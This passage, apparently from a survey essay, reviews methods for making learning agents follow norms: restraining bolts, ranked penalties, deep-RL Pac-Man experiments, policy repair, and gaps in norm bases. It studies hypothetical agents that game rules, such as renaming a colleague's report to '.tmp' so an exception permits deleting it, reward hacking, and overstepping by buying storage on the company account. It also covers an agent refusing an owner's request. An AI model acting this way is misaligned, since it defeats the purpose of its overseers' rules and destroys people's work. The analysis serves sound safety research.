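No reward value can both protect the tree and keep the agent from wasting time, because any value large enough to do the first makes wasting time worthwhile. An office agent that earned points for every minute without a wrongful deletion would have the same reason never to finish the job.

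Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the method. In a normative restraining bolt, each formula describes a violation and carries a penalty, so the agent gains nothing when the norm doesn't apply. With ♢ for "at some point" and U for "until", two office norms become:

```
n1:  ♢(colleagues ∧ delete)
n5:  ♢(deleted ∧ (¬restored U hour_over))
```

The second formula is true if the agent deletes a file wrongly and an hour passes before it restores the file.

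Software converts each formula into a small automaton that records how far a violation has progressed. It then adds the automaton's state to what the agent observes. When the automaton reaches its final state, the agent receives the penalty and the automaton resets. Without the reset, a merchant that had entered one dangerous area would have no reason to stay out of the next.

Separate penalties also make it possible to treat some violations as worse than others, whereas a single temporal formula could only divide behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable. In one test the merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and another 120 for failing to negotiate there. The total penalty was therefore 0 for staying out, 5 for entering and negotiating, and 125 for entering and fighting. The merchant learned to enter dangerous areas only where it had to, and to negotiate once there.

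An exception gives back the points that a norm's penalty takes away. The merchant lost 100 points for taking wood but got them back if it had no wood yet, so it took wood exactly once. A designer has to word such exceptions narrowly. If n2 gave points back for deleting any temporary file, including files that n1 doesn't protect, the office agent would gain points each time it deleted one of its own, and it could create temporary files just to delete them.

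### Calculating the penalties from a ranking

The designers of the first normative restraining bolts found suitable penalties by trial and error. In Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), the designer instead ranks the norms, and an algorithm calculates the penalties. MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns a separate Q value for each objective. Here each norm is an objective, and the task comes last. The algorithm works in three stages:

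1. It computes every policy that would be best under some choice of penalties.
2. It picks the policy that best follows the ranking. This policy violates the highest norm as little as possible, then the second-highest as little as possible without giving up anything on the first, and so on.
3. It uses linear programming to find the smallest penalties that make this policy better than all the others.

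In the main test, the merchant's highest-ranked norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the next was to stay out of dangerous areas. It had to cross one dangerous area to reach the market. It crossed only that one, although the route through a second offered more resources.

The algorithm set a penalty of 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though the deadline is the more important norm. This is presumably because the merchant already earns points at the market and needs little extra incentive to go there, while the resources in the second dangerous area give it a reason to enter. An auditor who ranked the norms by the size of their penalties would therefore put them in the wrong order.

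Neufeld and colleagues prove that an agent that learns the best policy under these penalties minimises violations in the ranked order. If the norms never conflict, it minimises violations of every norm at once. Both results depend on the agent finding the best policy, and both use a discounted count, in which later violations count for less. With γ = 0.9, a violation 20 steps away counts for about an eighth of one now, so the agent would prefer several distant violations to an immediate one.

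Keeping a Q value for each norm also lets the designer suspend a norm by setting its penalty to zero. In a test, a permission to take some wood came into force after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and then left the rest alone. After such a change, the designer may have to repeat the third stage of the calculation, but not the first, which needs by far the most computation. For two norms on the merchant's small map, the calculation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory. The number of policies to consider can grow exponentially with the number of states, so this method won't work for Pac-Man, let alone a disk with 200,000 files.

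### Conflicting norms in deep learning

Larger problems require neural networks, which estimate values for states the agent has never met. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler combined restraining bolts with two standard algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q values, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly in small steps. They used a smaller Pac-Man maze and added a duty to eat a ghost before Pac-Man's score reaches 100, which conflicts with the vegan ban. The duty generally takes priority, so the ideal agent eats exactly one ghost per game. A third norm requires Pac-Man to give up a turn after eating a ghost.

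Each row below averages 20 separately trained agents, which played 10,000 games each:

| Norms | Algorithm | Games in which Pac-Man missed the duty | Ghosts eaten against the ban, per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 64.7% | 3.71 | 84.2% |
| None | PPO | 72.7% | 3.64 | 85.2% |
| Ban | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93.1% |
| Ban | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89.2% |
| Duty and ban | DQN | 40.6% | 0.09 | 18.1% |
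| Duty and ban | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 81.7% |
| Duty, ban and lost turn | DQN | 11.9% | 0.86 | 77.4% |
| Duty, ban and lost turn | PPO | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90.0% |

Both algorithms learned the ban almost perfectly. With the conflicting duty, PPO came close to the ideal of one ghost per game, while DQN neglected the duty in two games out of five and lost most of its games. The comparison somewhat favors PPO, because the researchers had tuned the penalties for it, but DQN had also done much worse in earlier trials with fixed penalties. Oddly, DQN did far better once they added the third norm. Whether an agent obeys a norm base therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the norms, and a designer can't easily predict the result without training the agent.

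Agents that learned from images of the game also followed the ban, eating an average of 0.0009 ghosts per game, but didn't learn to handle the conflict. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay in the penalty for missing the duty, which arrives when the score reaches 100, long after the moves that caused it. Many office norms have similarly delayed penalties. For example, an agent that wrongly deletes a file in March may not learn of the complaint until June.

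PPO also had trouble with an exception. When the norms allowed Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts, PPO ate only 0.73 of them per game, compared with 1.82 without norms. DQN ate 1.90. PPO probably avoided both kinds of ghost because it had difficulty distinguishing them. An agent that can't reliably distinguish temporary files from other files would probably make the same mistake with n2, which would then be of little use.

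### The car that never leaves the garage

Neufeld and colleagues abandoned the strict ranking as well as the exact calculation. Suppose a self-driving car's highest norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip increases the risk of a collision, and under a strict ranking no lower-ranked benefit can outweigh even a tiny increase, so the car never leaves the garage. A strict ranking worked for the merchant because the map had no such risks. An office agent that put legal holds strictly first would have the same problem as the car.

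In the relaxed version, software tries many combinations of penalties, trains agents with each, and keeps the combination with the highest score on this measure:

```
(task reward / maximum reward)
   + sum over the norms of  bʳᵃⁿᵏ × (1 − violations / maximum violations)
```

A larger *b* brings the measure closer to a strict ranking. Neufeld and colleagues chose *b* = 10. They found that larger values improved compliance with the higher norm only slightly and made compliance with the lower norm much worse.

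This seems the right approach, but *b* = 10 is still quite strict. For a norm of rank 2, reducing violations by one percentage point of the maximum is worth as much as the whole task reward. The choice of maximum also matters. If 2,000 files are under hold and the agent could delete all of them, deleting one lowers the measure by 100/2,000, or 0.05. An agent that deleted one held file in every job would then score higher than one that deleted none if doing so gained it more than 5% of the maximum task reward. A legal department would not accept that, so the office would have to choose the maximum as carefully as the ranking.

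The search also takes a lot of computation. Each norm base needed 100 trials with five agents per trial, and the longest training runs took about five hours per agent on one processor core, or roughly 2,500 core-hours for all 500 agents.

### Repairing a finished policy

Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a compromise between filtering and retraining. Their program uses answer set programming to look for the smallest change to a learned policy's decisions that would make it comply. Because this is a planning problem, the repair can take account of later steps, which the supervisor can't do. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues later applied these "policy fixes" to deep learning and built them into the training, in a system called OFTEN-DeepRL.

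Neufeld and colleagues compare their results with the figures that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reported for both methods:

| Method | Violations of the vegan norm | Games won | Violations of the vegetarian norm | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolts with PPO | 0.005 | 89% | 0.024 | 88% |
| Restraining bolts with DQN | 0.009 | 93% | 0.053 | 90% |
| OFTEN-DeepRL | 0.06 | 89% | 0.03 | 88% |
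| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 88% | 0.05 | 74% |

Restraining bolts did best on the vegan norm, though they were trained on more games. The two repair methods handle only norms that require the agent to maintain some condition, so they couldn't be used in the tests with a conflicting duty. They also need a model of the environment written in advance, so they share the planner's problem with effects that nobody has described.

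### Filtering or training

| | Filtering with a supervisor | Training with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The agent never takes an action that the theory proves forbidden if another is available | The agent minimises expected violations, if it has learned the best policy |
| Changing the norms | Takes effect at the next action | Usually requires retraining |
| Foresight | None | The agent learns to avoid situations in which it would have to violate a norm |
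| Wrong labels | Affect the current decision and appear in the log | Can affect everything the agent learns, and are hard to trace |

The first guarantee is more useful for irreversible acts, because it applies to each deletion and doesn't depend on how well the agent has learned. With deep learning, the second guarantee no longer applies, and the designer has only measured violation rates. Those rates can be very low. The vegan agents trained with restraining bolts ate fewer ghosts than the filtered ones, in a maze where ghosts were harder to avoid. But 0.005 violations per game is one in every 200 games, and users would notice an office agent that wrongly deleted a file in one job out of 200.

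A trained agent can adapt to a new fact more easily than to a new norm. If the legal department puts another file under hold, the agent can respond without retraining, as long as it can observe which files are under hold. If the office adds n6, which protects open files, the agent has to learn what n6 means for every situation it might meet. Ordered restraining bolts make it easy to suspend a norm that the agent has already learned, but not to add a new one.

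All these methods rely on labels such as `scared` or `held` to describe what is true in each situation. In the Pac-Man tests the game supplied the labels, even for the agents that learned from images, so they were always correct. Neufeld and colleagues warn that using software to recognise the labels would lead to undeserved and missing penalties. Random errors may be tolerable. If the software misses one held file in ten, the average penalty for deleting held files falls by a tenth, and a designer can compensate with a larger penalty. Systematic errors are worse, because if the software misses every held file in one folder, the agent learns that it can delete files there without penalty, and correcting the labels later may not change its policy until somebody retrains it.

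It is also harder to find out why a trained agent did something wrong, because its Q values don't record which norm produced them. Neufeld suggests running the prover again whenever the agent violates a norm. This would show which norms the agent broke, but not why it learned to break them.

A designer can combine the two methods. In a small Pac-Man maze, filtering alone had sharply reduced the number of wins. An agent that first trained with penalties and then acted under the supervisor performed much better and met fewer situations in which it had to violate a norm. This combination would suit the office. The agent should train on a copy of the disk, because it learns not to delete protected files by deleting some and being penalized. The supervisor can then check every deletion on the real disk.

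## When an agent creates the exception that frees it from a norm

A supervisor that checks every deletion can still allow one that nobody in the office would accept. Suppose the largest file on the shared disk is a colleague's report. The agent renames `report.docx` to `report.tmp`, and the software that supplies the facts treats any `.tmp` file as temporary.

| | Before renaming | After renaming |
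|---|---|---|
| Facts | colleagues | colleagues, temporary |
| n1 | Applicable | Applicable |
| n2 | Discarded | Applicable, and no applicable rule outranks it |
| Conclusion | +∂O ¬delete | −∂O ¬delete |
| In words | Forbidden | Not forbidden |

No norm mentions renaming, so the agent may rename the report. The defeater n2 then blocks the prohibition on deleting it, so the agent may delete it too. Requiring a proved permission doesn't help if the office has added n2 > n1, because the theory then proves +∂P delete. There has been no breach, so n5 doesn't require the agent to restore the report or tell its owner. An auditor reading the log would find that n2 was applied correctly.

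An absolute ban on deletion has no such loophole, because no fact can lift it. The exceptions that make a norm base usable also create the loophole. A norm's conditions can create a similar loophole. Norm n1 protects files that belong to a colleague, so an agent that can change a file's owner could make itself the owner of the report, and n1 would no longer apply.

Alcaraz calls it norm avoidance when an agent formally follows a norm but gets round its purpose, for instance by deliberately triggering an exception.

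### From cottages to ghosts

Alcaraz traces the worry to deontic logic in the 1990s, particularly to holiday cottage rules that ban fences except by the sea. Prakken and Sergot use those rules in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* to distinguish exceptions from violations.

Owners can't move a cottage to the sea to qualify for that exception. If the rules instead allowed fences for people who keep dogs, some owners might get a dog just so they could put up a fence. Dog adoptions rose during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because people wanted a way around the restrictions on going out. Alcaraz points out that there is nothing wrong with walking a dog that someone already had or would have adopted anyway.

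Later logicians distinguished the facts an agent controls from those it doesn't. Alcaraz also cites *Deliberate Robbery, or the Calculating Samaritan* (van der Torre and Tan, 1998), which uses the example of a deliberating robber to show that two schemes for defeasible reasoning have counterintuitive consequences.

Alcaraz's example for learning agents is a version of vegan Pac-Man. Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it to protect itself. Eating ghosts also earns points, so Pac-Man has a reason to abuse the exception by moving next to orange ones. The exception is also badly drafted, because Pac-Man can only eat ghosts that are close to it, so the exception covers nearly every chance it gets to eat an orange one.

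Neufeld and colleagues also tested a narrower exception, in which eating one ghost lifted the vegan ban only for ghosts of the same colour. Pac-Man violated the ban in 57 of 1,000 games and ate a second ghost in 11 of those. Pac-Man had also eaten 43 ghosts under the plain ban, so the increase could easily be chance, though Neufeld and colleagues plausibly attribute it to the extra rewards.

### When an exception excuses the agent

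Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, compared several remedies on a set of example cases. Alcaraz's thesis gives the definition behind them. It separates violating a norm that is in force from failing to comply with a norm that an exception has defeated. Non-compliance of the second kind is norm avoidance unless the agent has one of two excuses:

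- Something outside the agent's control defeated the norm, and the agent can't reach its goal while complying with it.
- The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no other compliant path would have left the norm in force.

(As worded, the definition condemns an act if either excuse is missing. But the two can hardly apply together, and some of the behaviour that Alcaraz counts as correct has only one of them.)

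The agent that renamed the report has neither excuse, because it caused the exception itself and had no other goal that required renaming the file. If another program had labelled the report temporary, the agent could use the first excuse, but only if it had no other way to free the space.

That last requirement suits some exceptions better than others. A car that may drive on the pavement when the road is blocked should still take a detour if there is one. But n2 exists because the office is happy for the agent to delete caches. Under the definition, an agent still avoids n1 if it deletes a colleague's cache when it could have compressed its own files. Alcaraz acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an exception removes a duty entirely or leaves it with some force, and doubts that an agent can do so without more expert knowledge.

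### Responsibility from learned values

To apply the definition, the agent has to know whether it caused the exception. Alcaraz has the agent learn another Q value, Q_D(*s*, *a*), which estimates whether a norm will be defeated if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The value is 0 if the norm will stay in force and −1 if an exception is certain to defeat it. The agent is responsible for the defeat if it could have chosen an action with a higher value.

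| Situation | Q_D for renaming the report | Q_D for leaving it alone | Is an agent that renames it responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else will label the report as temporary | −1 | 0 | Yes |
| A nightly program will label it as temporary anyway | −1 | −1 | No |

Ordinary Q-learning adds up rewards along a path, which would distort this value. A norm that stayed defeated for ten steps would score −10, and one that stayed defeated for five would score −5, so the agent would seem responsible just for taking a longer route. Alcaraz therefore moves Q_D towards the worse of two numbers:

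```
min( 0 or −1 for this step,  highest Q_D in the new state )
```

The agent also has to remember which norms it has defeated, because it may use the exception much later. In the office, it would have to remember them from one job to the next. Otherwise it could rename a report in March and delete it in June without being held responsible for creating the exception.

This test of responsibility is broad. If the agent could have stopped the nightly program from labelling the report but didn't, it is responsible for the label. Asking permission causes a similar problem. Suppose n1 has an exception for files whose owners agree to the deletion. Asking a colleague for permission makes that exception more likely to apply. If the colleague agrees and the agent deletes the file, this counts as norm avoidance, even though most offices would think the agent had done what it should. Alcaraz suggests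 trying other definitions of responsibility, including legal ones.

### Three remedies and six small cases

Each remedy is a strict order of priorities, which the agent applies one after another.

| Remedy | Priorities, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Lex | Avoid violations; avoid using exceptions that the agent caused; maximise reward |
| Lex-C | Avoid violations; avoid using exceptions that the agent caused; reach goals; comply even with defeated norms; maximise reward |
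| Lex-O | The same as Lex-C, except that the agent may use an exception that it caused on a compliant path to another goal |

Alcaraz tested them on six small cases that differ in whether the agent caused the exception, whether it could have reached its goal while complying with the norm, and whether another goal required it to cause the exception.

| Case | Correct behaviour | Methods that failed |
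|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement only if the road is blocked. It is, and there is no detour. | Use the pavement | None |
| The road is blocked, but there is a detour. | Take the detour | Reward-maximising policy, Lex |
| An energy agent may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. It could use less on purpose, then buy cheap energy to store. | Use the optimal amount and buy nothing | Reward-maximising policy |
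| The energy agent uses less because it shares some with its neighbours. | Share, then buy | Reward-maximising policy, Lex, Lex-C |
| A tram may speed only if it is late. It could leave on time. | Leave on time | Reward-maximising policy |
| The tram is at a busy stop, where waiting lets it serve more people. | Wait, obey the speed limit and shorten the next stop | Reward-maximising policy |

The reward-maximising policy was right in one of the six cases, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. When two paths tied under a method, Alcaraz recorded the worse one, which made the test stricter.

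The reward-maximising policy is a weak comparison because it ignores norms, and in three of its five failures it simply violated the norm. A better comparison would be an agent that first avoids violations and then maximises reward, since such an agent is the most likely to look for exceptions. Alcaraz also built the cases from the same factors as the definition, so the results show that Lex-O carries out the definition but don't test whether it is right. The case that separates Lex-O from Lex-C is also debatable. Alcaraz thinks the energy agent should be able to buy after sharing, but suggests Lex-C for people who disagree.

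### The tram that waits so that it may speed

The tram earns more if it picks up more passengers. If it waits at the stop, it becomes late, the exception lifts the speed limit, and it can make up the time by speeding. It has three options:

| Option | Violates the speed limit? | Uses an exception that it caused? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the stop | No | No | Lowest |
| Wait for more passengers, then speed | No | Yes | Highest |
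| Leave on time | No | No | Middle |

Avoiding violations doesn't rule out any of the three options, because the tram speeds only once it is late, when the speed limit no longer applies. Lex's second priority rules out waiting, because the tram could have left on time and kept the limit in force, which makes it responsible for the exception. Of the other two options, leaving on time has the higher reward.

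If a broken-down car had blocked the line instead, the tram would have been late whatever it did. It would not be responsible for the delay, so Lex would let it speed.

### What remains untested

In all six cases, each action has one certain result. On a real tram line, almost anything the driver does slightly changes the chance of being late. Holding the doors for a slow passenger might raise it by 1%, and under Alcaraz's test the tram would be responsible for a later delay. A strict order of priorities makes the problem worse. A tram using Lex could never wait for anyone, like the car in Neufeld and colleagues' example that never leaves the garage. Alcaraz suggests allowing a margin of error at each stage. This seems necessary, but a tram could still make itself late through many small delays, each within the margin.

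Alcaraz also leaves open what happens when several agents work together. Suppose one office agent sorts files and another frees up storage. The first labels a colleague's report as temporary, and the second deletes it. Checking each agent separately would miss the problem, because one creates the exception and the other acts on it.

Lex-C and Lex-O need somebody to mark the states in which the agent reaches a goal. If the agent can reach the same goal three times, the designer has to list it as three goals. Alcaraz hopes that software could find these states automatically. Marking them correctly matters even more under Lex-O, because serving another goal can excuse the creation of an exception. If a designer also gave the office agent the goal of labelling old drafts as temporary, Lex-O would allow the agent to label a colleague's draft and then delete it, because the labelling served a separate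 goal.

Alcaraz acknowledges that no existing method guarantees an agent will never avoid norms, and that agents which plan or reason symbolically will need their own remedies.

### Norm avoidance and reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when an agent does well on the reward its designer wrote but badly on what the designer wanted. Alcaraz treats norm avoidance as a separate problem because the agent does complete its real task, though in a way nobody expected. The office agent, for example, does free 50 GB. Alcaraz says either problem can occur without the other.

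But this distinction depends on how narrowly we define the task. If the office wanted 50 GB freed without losing anyone's work, the agent failed. For an agent that learns from penalties, the norms are also part of the reward. A penalty that disappears when the agent renames a file is a poor measure of what the office wants, and exploiting it is reward hacking in the ordinary sense. Alcaraz's review of related work comes close to this view, describing "reward gaming" as maximising reward while getting round the spirit of a norm.

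The better reason for keeping two terms is that norm avoidance doesn't require a reward. A planner given only a goal and n1 to n5 could find the plan "rename, then delete" without learning anything. The remedy can also differ, because designers can read a list of exceptions before they train or run the agent, but often discover reward hacking only when an agent does something strange. For agents that learn from penalties, norm avoidance is best seen as a kind of reward hacking that designers can partly predict.

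### Writing exceptions that the agent cannot create

The simplest precaution is to make an exception depend only on facts that the agent can't change. The office could rewrite n2 like this:

```
n2:  temporary, ¬labelled_by_agent  ⇝O  delete
```

Renaming the report then achieves nothing, because the label came from the agent. Another option is to record which files are temporary before each job starts and apply n2 only to those. Neither option requires learning, and both work with a planner or a supervisor.

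Each has drawbacks. With the rewritten n2, the agent can't clean up temporary copies that it made and labelled for a colleague. If the list is made at the start of the job, caches that appear later stay on the disk until the next job, and a report that the agent renames during one job will be on the list for the next. The office also needs a record of labels that the agent can't edit. Some exceptions have to depend on the agent's own behaviour. A tram can always make itself late, so its designer would have to limit the exception to delays with particular causes, such as a blocked line, and would probably miss some.

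The office could instead ban the first step:

```
n7:  colleagues  ⇒O  ¬label_temporary
```

This norm needs constitutive norms for every way of labelling a file, including renaming it, moving it to a temporary folder and editing its properties. Even if the agent violates n7, the file is still temporary and n2 still permits the deletion, so the office would need another rule to keep n1 in force after such a violation.

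The agent should be able to bring about some exceptions, because the office wants it to be free to ask for consent. A designer could mark which exceptions the agent may bring about, much as Weld and Etzioni's planner needs a specification of which parts of a constraint it may make true. The designer would have to make this decision for each exception and check which of the agent's actions could trigger it. If the description of those actions were incomplete, the designer could miss a loophole.

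## Judging whether the norms are complete enough

Closing the renaming loophole fixes one gap in the norm base, but the office still has to judge whether the other gaps matter. A norm base can be incomplete in several ways, and people can't find every gap by rereading the norms.

### Four kinds of gap

| What is missing | What happens on the shared disk |
|---|---|
| A norm | The agent buys 50 GB of extra storage on the company's account, because no norm mentions spending money. |
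| An exception | A colleague asks the agent to delete her old recordings. The agent refuses, because n1 has no exception for an owner's request. |
| A link between a concept and what the agent can observe | A colleague leaves a dataset in the `/tmp` folder overnight. The software labels everything in that folder as temporary, so the agent deletes the dataset under n2. |
| A predicted effect | The agent deletes a temporary lock file, which was there to stop two programs from writing to the same report. One program then overwrites the other's work. |

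An author can find the missing norm or exception by thinking about what happens in the office. Rereading n1 and n2 won't prevent the loss of the dataset or the report, because both norms are worded as the office wants. The office loses the dataset because the software's test for "temporary" is too crude, and it loses the report because nobody recorded what lock files do.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful side effects in coding agents, distinguishes deleting generated temporary files, which a user may well want, from deleting unrelated files in `/tmp`, which it counts as unintended excess. This distinction would have protected the dataset. An office could turn it into a constitutive norm, but the agent would then have to find out which program created each file, and some systems don't record that.

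Proofs about a logic don't rule out such gaps. Olson and colleagues prove that their calculus never makes the same act both permissible and impermissible, but they assume the agent has the background knowledge to work out which acts a norm covers. An agent that doesn't know what a lock file does can ruin the report without contradicting itself.

### What each closure assumption does with a gap

A closure assumption gives the agent an answer about every act, so in a narrow sense it completes any norm base. The answer may still be wrong. Suppose the office has ranked n2 above n1, so that the agent can prove it may delete a colleague's temporary files:

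| Gap | Permissive closure | Prohibitive closure |
|---|---|---|
| No norm about spending money | Buys the storage | Doesn't buy it |
| No exception to n1 for an owner's request | Keeps the recordings | Keeps the recordings |
| No exception to n2 for files that are open in a program | Deletes the open file | Deletes the open file |
| `/tmp` counts as temporary | Deletes the dataset | Deletes the dataset |
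| Nobody has described what lock files do | Deletes the lock file | Deletes the lock file |

Prohibitive closure prevents only the purchase. In the last three rows the agent has an express permission, and a closure assumption applies only when it has none. A permission that is too broad can therefore do damage under either assumption, so an office that chooses prohibitive closure should check its permissions more carefully than its prohibitions.

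Prohibitive closure also blocks harmless acts that nobody thought to permit, such as opening a folder to see how large it is. The office would have to list a great many ordinary acts before the agent could do any work. But people will notice a gap like this within minutes, whereas they may not notice the extra storage until the invoice arrives.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test that applies prohibitive closure to office agents. For each of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, the designers listed the changes that the user had authorised. Any other change counted as damage, apart from minor bookkeeping. Three independent annotators then reviewed a sample of changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 of them, and that majority agreed with the designers' list in 72 cases. Explicit permissions can therefore match people's judgement fairly well. But the designers had to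 write a list for every task, and background norms should make that work unnecessary.

### Estimating how many norms are missing

We can use the overlap between two lists of norms to estimate how many norms are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

As an illustration, suppose two reviewers independently list the norms that an office agent needs. One lists 40, the other lists 30, and 20 norms appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, which is half. If that reviewer also found half of all the norms there are, then the 30 norms on the second list are half of the total:

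```
40 × 30 / 20  =  60 norms in total
40 + 30 − 20  =  50 norms on at least one list
60 − 50       =  10 norms on neither list
```

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a norm more likely to be on the other. Reviewers who share assumptions think of the same norms and overlook the same norms, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

The error can be large. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the office needs 100 norms. Each reviewer has a 70% chance of listing each of 50 norms that come easily to mind, and a 10% chance of listing each of the other 50. On average each reviewer lists 40 norms, with 25 on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 64, which implies that 9 norms are missing, when 45 are. Prohibitions that everybody takes for granted, such as n1, may well be among those that rarely come to mind.

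Choosing reviewers with different backgrounds helps, but it can cause the opposite error. If a lawyer lists only legal norms and a system administrator lists only technical ones, the lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high. A log of accidents and near misses might make a better second list, because an accident can reveal a norm that nobody had thought of.

Someone also has to decide when two differently worded norms are the same. If the reviewers in the first example had 20 norms in common but the office recognised only 10 of the matches, the estimate would double to 120. This risk is serious because experienced coders who separately encoded Australia's Copyright Act rarely produced matching rules. The estimate also gives a norm about tidy folder names the same weight as n3, so an office would learn more from separate estimates for norms that prevent irreversible harm.

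### How small gaps add up

Coverage that looks good for a single step can be poor for a whole task. If the norms are adequate for 95% of steps and gaps occur independently, the chance of completing 100 steps without meeting a gap is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. With 99.9% coverage, it is about 90%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the coverage of an office norm base.

Tasks of this length aren't unusual. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated office work and recorded a median of 22 tool calls per run, which rose to 41 when they pressed the agents to finish the task. If the norms covered 95% of calls, an agent would have about a 32% chance of meeting no gap in 22 calls and about a 12% chance in 41.

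Independence is a pessimistic assumption for repetitive work. If an agent deletes 100 similar caches, the norms probably cover all the deletions or none of them, so the chance of meeting no gap stays close to 95%. A gap also does no harm if the agent happens to do the right thing.

Search makes an agent more likely to exploit a gap in the norms. If one of 1,000 plans for freeing 50 GB uses a gap, an agent that picks a plan at random has a 0.1% chance of choosing it, and a tester who tries 100 of the plans at random has a 10% chance of seeing it. A planner that compares all 1,000 and chooses the quickest will use the gap whenever that plan is the quickest, which it may well be, because the norms have already ruled out the other shortcuts. The planner only has to prefer quick plans for this to happen; it doesn't have to be looking for a loophole, as in norm avoidance.

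Random testing therefore makes a norm base look safer than it is. A better test is to have a capable planner search for the most efficient plans that the norms allow, then have people read the first fifty or so. If a reader finds a plan objectionable, the norms probably have a gap.

### Whether common sense fits on a list

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) that adding more rules would never be enough, because common sense is largely a skill and not a store of facts and rules. Any rule needs a judgement about when it applies, and if someone writes that judgement down as another rule, the new rule needs a judgement too. An experienced office manager can see that a file called `final_v2_USE_THIS` probably matters without consulting a rule about file names.

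This seems right about office managers, but an agent may not have to work the way they do. Tax software doesn't reason like an accountant, but it gets most ordinary returns right because its designers limited the questions it has to answer. Dreyfus's argument is most convincing when an agent has a wide range of tasks and must decide for itself which facts are relevant.

In 1987 the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had helped develop nonmonotonic logic with Jon Doyle, attacked the logical approach. Doyle's commentary on the attack, *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987), described its targets as the views that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is the proper theory of thinking. Doyle largely agreed with McDermott's observations.

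One of McDermott's reasons came from work with Steve Hanks on default rules about change. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a person. By default, loaded guns stay loaded and living people stay alive. Default logic produces the expected extension, in which the person dies, but also one in which the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait. The defaults give no reason to prefer the first extension. Later researchers found ways to exclude the strange one, but the example showed that sensible defaults can together produce an implausible prediction.

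McCarthy replied in notes headed *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), written before the critique appeared in print. He thought some of the difficulties McDermott raised were real and others imaginary, and he listed several problems, including the qualification problem and the frame problem (how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged). He remained optimistic but thought solving them all might take a long time.

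McDermott's critique is less damaging to a norm base than to a fully logical agent, because an office can use logic for the final verdict on a deletion and leave perception and prediction to other software. But that software then has to supply the concepts and effects, where people are least likely to notice a gap. The survey *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* reports considerable work on space, physics and everyday psychology, but says that little is known about representing social institutions, which include ownership, consent and legal holds.

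Moral particularists such as Dancy doubt that general rules underlie our reasons. Horty replies to Dancy in the article *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), but his reply doesn't show that the rules would fit into a norm base, because the defaults could be general and still too numerous to write down.

Vayrynen (2004) points out in *Particularism and Default Reasons* that when a default reason rests on a claim about what is normal, that claim doesn't settle how many cases the reason holds in. That depends on how the world happens to be. On a disk where nine in ten of a colleague's files are caches, n2 defeats n1 most of the time, although n1 is still the default. An office has to look at its files to work out how often its norms will give the right answer, because the norms alone don't determine this.

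Lenat, who built Cyc, bet that common sense was finite and that people could enter enough of it by hand. The project's length is a reason to doubt that anyone will finish a general list, but it doesn't show that the list is infinite.

### A short list for the worst outcomes

A more modest case for background norms doesn't need a complete list. Most omissions cost little, so a few broad defaults against the worst outcomes might prevent most of the harm. Lee and colleagues' test covers seven types of risk, which would make a reasonable first draft:

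- moving money without approval
- sending confidential data outside the organisation
- destroying data that people must keep
- stopping something that other people's work depends on
- weakening security
- contacting outsiders without approval
- using emergency procedures to get round a restriction

The purchase of extra storage would breach the first of these, although nobody had thought of storage.

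Some evidence supports concentrating on a few areas. In the office test from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents made unauthorised changes in 337 runs, and in 169 of those at least one change was visible outside the organisation. A single default, "ask before anything leaves the organisation", would have applied in about half of those runs. The test didn't measure how serious each change was, so it doesn't show how much of the harm the default would have prevented.

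*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar concentration among agents that maintain software systems. Agents went beyond the necessary scope in 60% to 77% of runs on tasks that affected live shared systems, such as those that route traffic or manage capacity, compared with 14% to 38% on other types of task. A default that made the agent ask before changing a live system would cover the tasks with the highest rates.

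A broad default leaves most of its content to other rules. "Don't destroy data that people must keep" is easy to write, but the agent still has to know which data those are. In one of Lee and colleagues' scenarios, the protected items are mailboxes under a litigation hold, and the agent has to connect an internal document with what a work tool displays. A short list of broad defaults makes it less likely that a norm is missing, but does much less to prevent missing concepts and effects.

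### How contracts work despite their gaps

People routinely manage with incomplete instructions. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare the gaps in a contract with the gap between what a designer specifies for an AI system and what people value. A contract is incomplete if it doesn't specify what to do in every contingency. They note that human contracts are usually, perhaps necessarily, incomplete.

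Suppose a company hires somebody to clear space in its archive, and the contract doesn't mention burning the records. If the worker burned them, a court would very probably still find a breach, because courts read terms into contracts, considering trade custom and what the parties could reasonably have expected. The worker knows this, or at least knows what the company would think, so the question rarely reaches a court.

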